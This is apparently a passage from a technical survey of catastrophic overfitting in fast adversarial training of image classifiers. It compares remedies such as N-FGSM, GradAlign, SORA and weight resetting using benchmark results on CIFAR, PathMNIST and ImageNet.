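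They also found unusually large or small weights in collapsed networks, and penalising these outliers kept training stable. Pan's results suggest that the damage is more widespread. He restored the 20% of weight groups that had changed most to their pre-collapse values, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two findings are compatible if the outliers are scattered across many layers.

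*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Any of these mechanisms could cause this.

Lost linearity is the best supported of these accounts, because it appears in every detailed record of a collapse and penalising it can prevent one. The drift and backdoor accounts are possible explanations of how linearity is lost, and both could be partly right.

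### Remedies that change the noise or the loss

N-FGSM, a method from 2022, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result:

δ = η + α sign(∇L(x + η)), with η between −kε and kε and k > 1

This needs no extra gradient. It also complicates the claim that randomness helps by shortening the perturbation, because with k = 2 and α = ε the root mean square change is about 1.5ε, longer than an FGSM step. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) likewise suggests that adding noise to the training images may be enough to avoid collapse without a gradient-alignment term.

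GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))]

where λ sets its strength. To lower the penalty, the developer has to differentiate a gradient with respect to the weights, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. They saw no collapse even at ε = 32 levels. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, however, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16 levels. The training settings differed, and no experiment identifies which difference matters.

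Another kind of penalty acts on the error of the linear approximation itself. Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019 to look for the δ that maximises

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

and to penalise that value. The search takes several steps, so according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion it needs about as much computation as PGD training. ELLE, from 2024, also encourages local linearity but takes less than half as long as PGD training.

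### Adapting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues adjust the attack rather than the loss. Let p = sign(g). Along this direction, a second-order approximation of the loss is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

If the curvature term is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). A second gradient g′, taken after a step of size α₀, replaces the Hessian H. Since g′ ≈ g + α₀Hp,

α* = α₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

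For example, suppose the slope of the loss along the step falls from 0.5 at the original image to 0.25 after 4 levels. The ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ is 0.5, so the best step is 8 levels. If the slope hasn't fallen, the loss has no peak and the method uses its largest allowed step, 2ε.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already backpropagates through the perturbed image and only has to continue to the input. SORA sets the next step using a running average of the ratio from earlier batches, then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. It starts from random noise and doesn't clip the result to ε, so a pixel can move by up to 3ε in training.

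The same two gradients give a warning signal called PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient at the start of the step and the gradient at its end. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign reacts earlier than other measures, but in this run gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign. PertAlign's advantage over gradient alignment is that it takes less computation.

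### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy replaces the weights w with their average w̄ when accuracy under PGD-10 on a validation set falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far. Testing 1,000 validation images takes 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, about a tenth of what FGSM training uses. The remedy is sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network ended with 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

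The reset isn't enough to fix plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan studied the collapse. It reached only 38.34% there because the average drifted too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a different training loss, which adds two penalties to the cross-entropy on unperturbed images. The first is m‖z_c − z_a‖₂², where z_c and z_a are the logits for an image before and after the attack. The second is the nuclear norm of the matrix of these differences over the whole batch, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and measures its overall size. Each batch then needs three forward passes instead of two.

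Four CIFAR-10 runs with resets enabled averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none collapsed. With resets disabled, two of four runs collapsed and the other two averaged 50.67%. This comparison overstates the effect of the resets, because only one of the four runs with resets enabled had one. One seed that collapsed with resets disabled survived with them enabled even though no reset occurred, so its survival was due to chance. Pan notes that even adding measurements changes which seeds collapse, and calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

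### Single-step and PGD training under one protocol

The comparison figures come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which covers 21 training methods, including two versions of PGD training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each method is used to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at ε = 8 levels without extra data. The checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images is kept. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for some of these methods, with training times for CIFAR-10.

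| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 33 |
| Random start (Wong and colleagues) | 43.09 | 21.42 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 49 |
| NuAT, nuclear-norm penalty | 50.10 | 14.41 | 49 |
| LIET, removes label information | 49.99 | 26.64 | 43 |
| Pan's penalties with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 63 |
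| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 117 |

The last row, PGD training with averaged weights, is the right reference because the single-step methods in the benchmark also use averaged weights. Averaging alone adds 6 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, more than the difference between N-FGSM and the best single-step method. None of the single-step methods surpasses the averaged version of PGD training on either CIFAR dataset, although Pan and Yao conclude from their benchmark that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET leads by 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs.

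Pan's method matches averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100, in about half the time. No reset occurred in his CIFAR-100 runs, so the result there is due to the penalties. He tuned the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, with AutoAttack results for many settings, but used published results for the competing methods. Tuning may therefore explain part of his lead of about half a point over LIET.

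The protocol makes some collapses hard to see in the reported scores. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% rather than zero because the developer keeps a checkpoint from before the collapse and averages the weights. ELLE's low mean probably includes one collapsed run, since its three runs have a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would fit two results of about 47% and one of about 3%.

Ranking these methods requires a stronger attack than 50-step PGD. SSAT, another single-step method in the benchmark, has 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack.

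### Other datasets

Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets with the same settings. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks with ε set to 8 levels on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. AAER penalises the abnormal examples described above.

| Training method | PathMNIST (%) | ImageNet, 100 classes (%) |
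|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 1.90 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 1.89 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 35.54 | 18.56 |

SORA's adaptive rule reduced the step size repeatedly on PathMNIST, but kept it at the largest allowed value almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, the dataset that researchers use most often to compare these methods. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. The FastAT benchmark doesn't include SORA, so there is no comparison of SORA with LIET or Pan's method under equal conditions.
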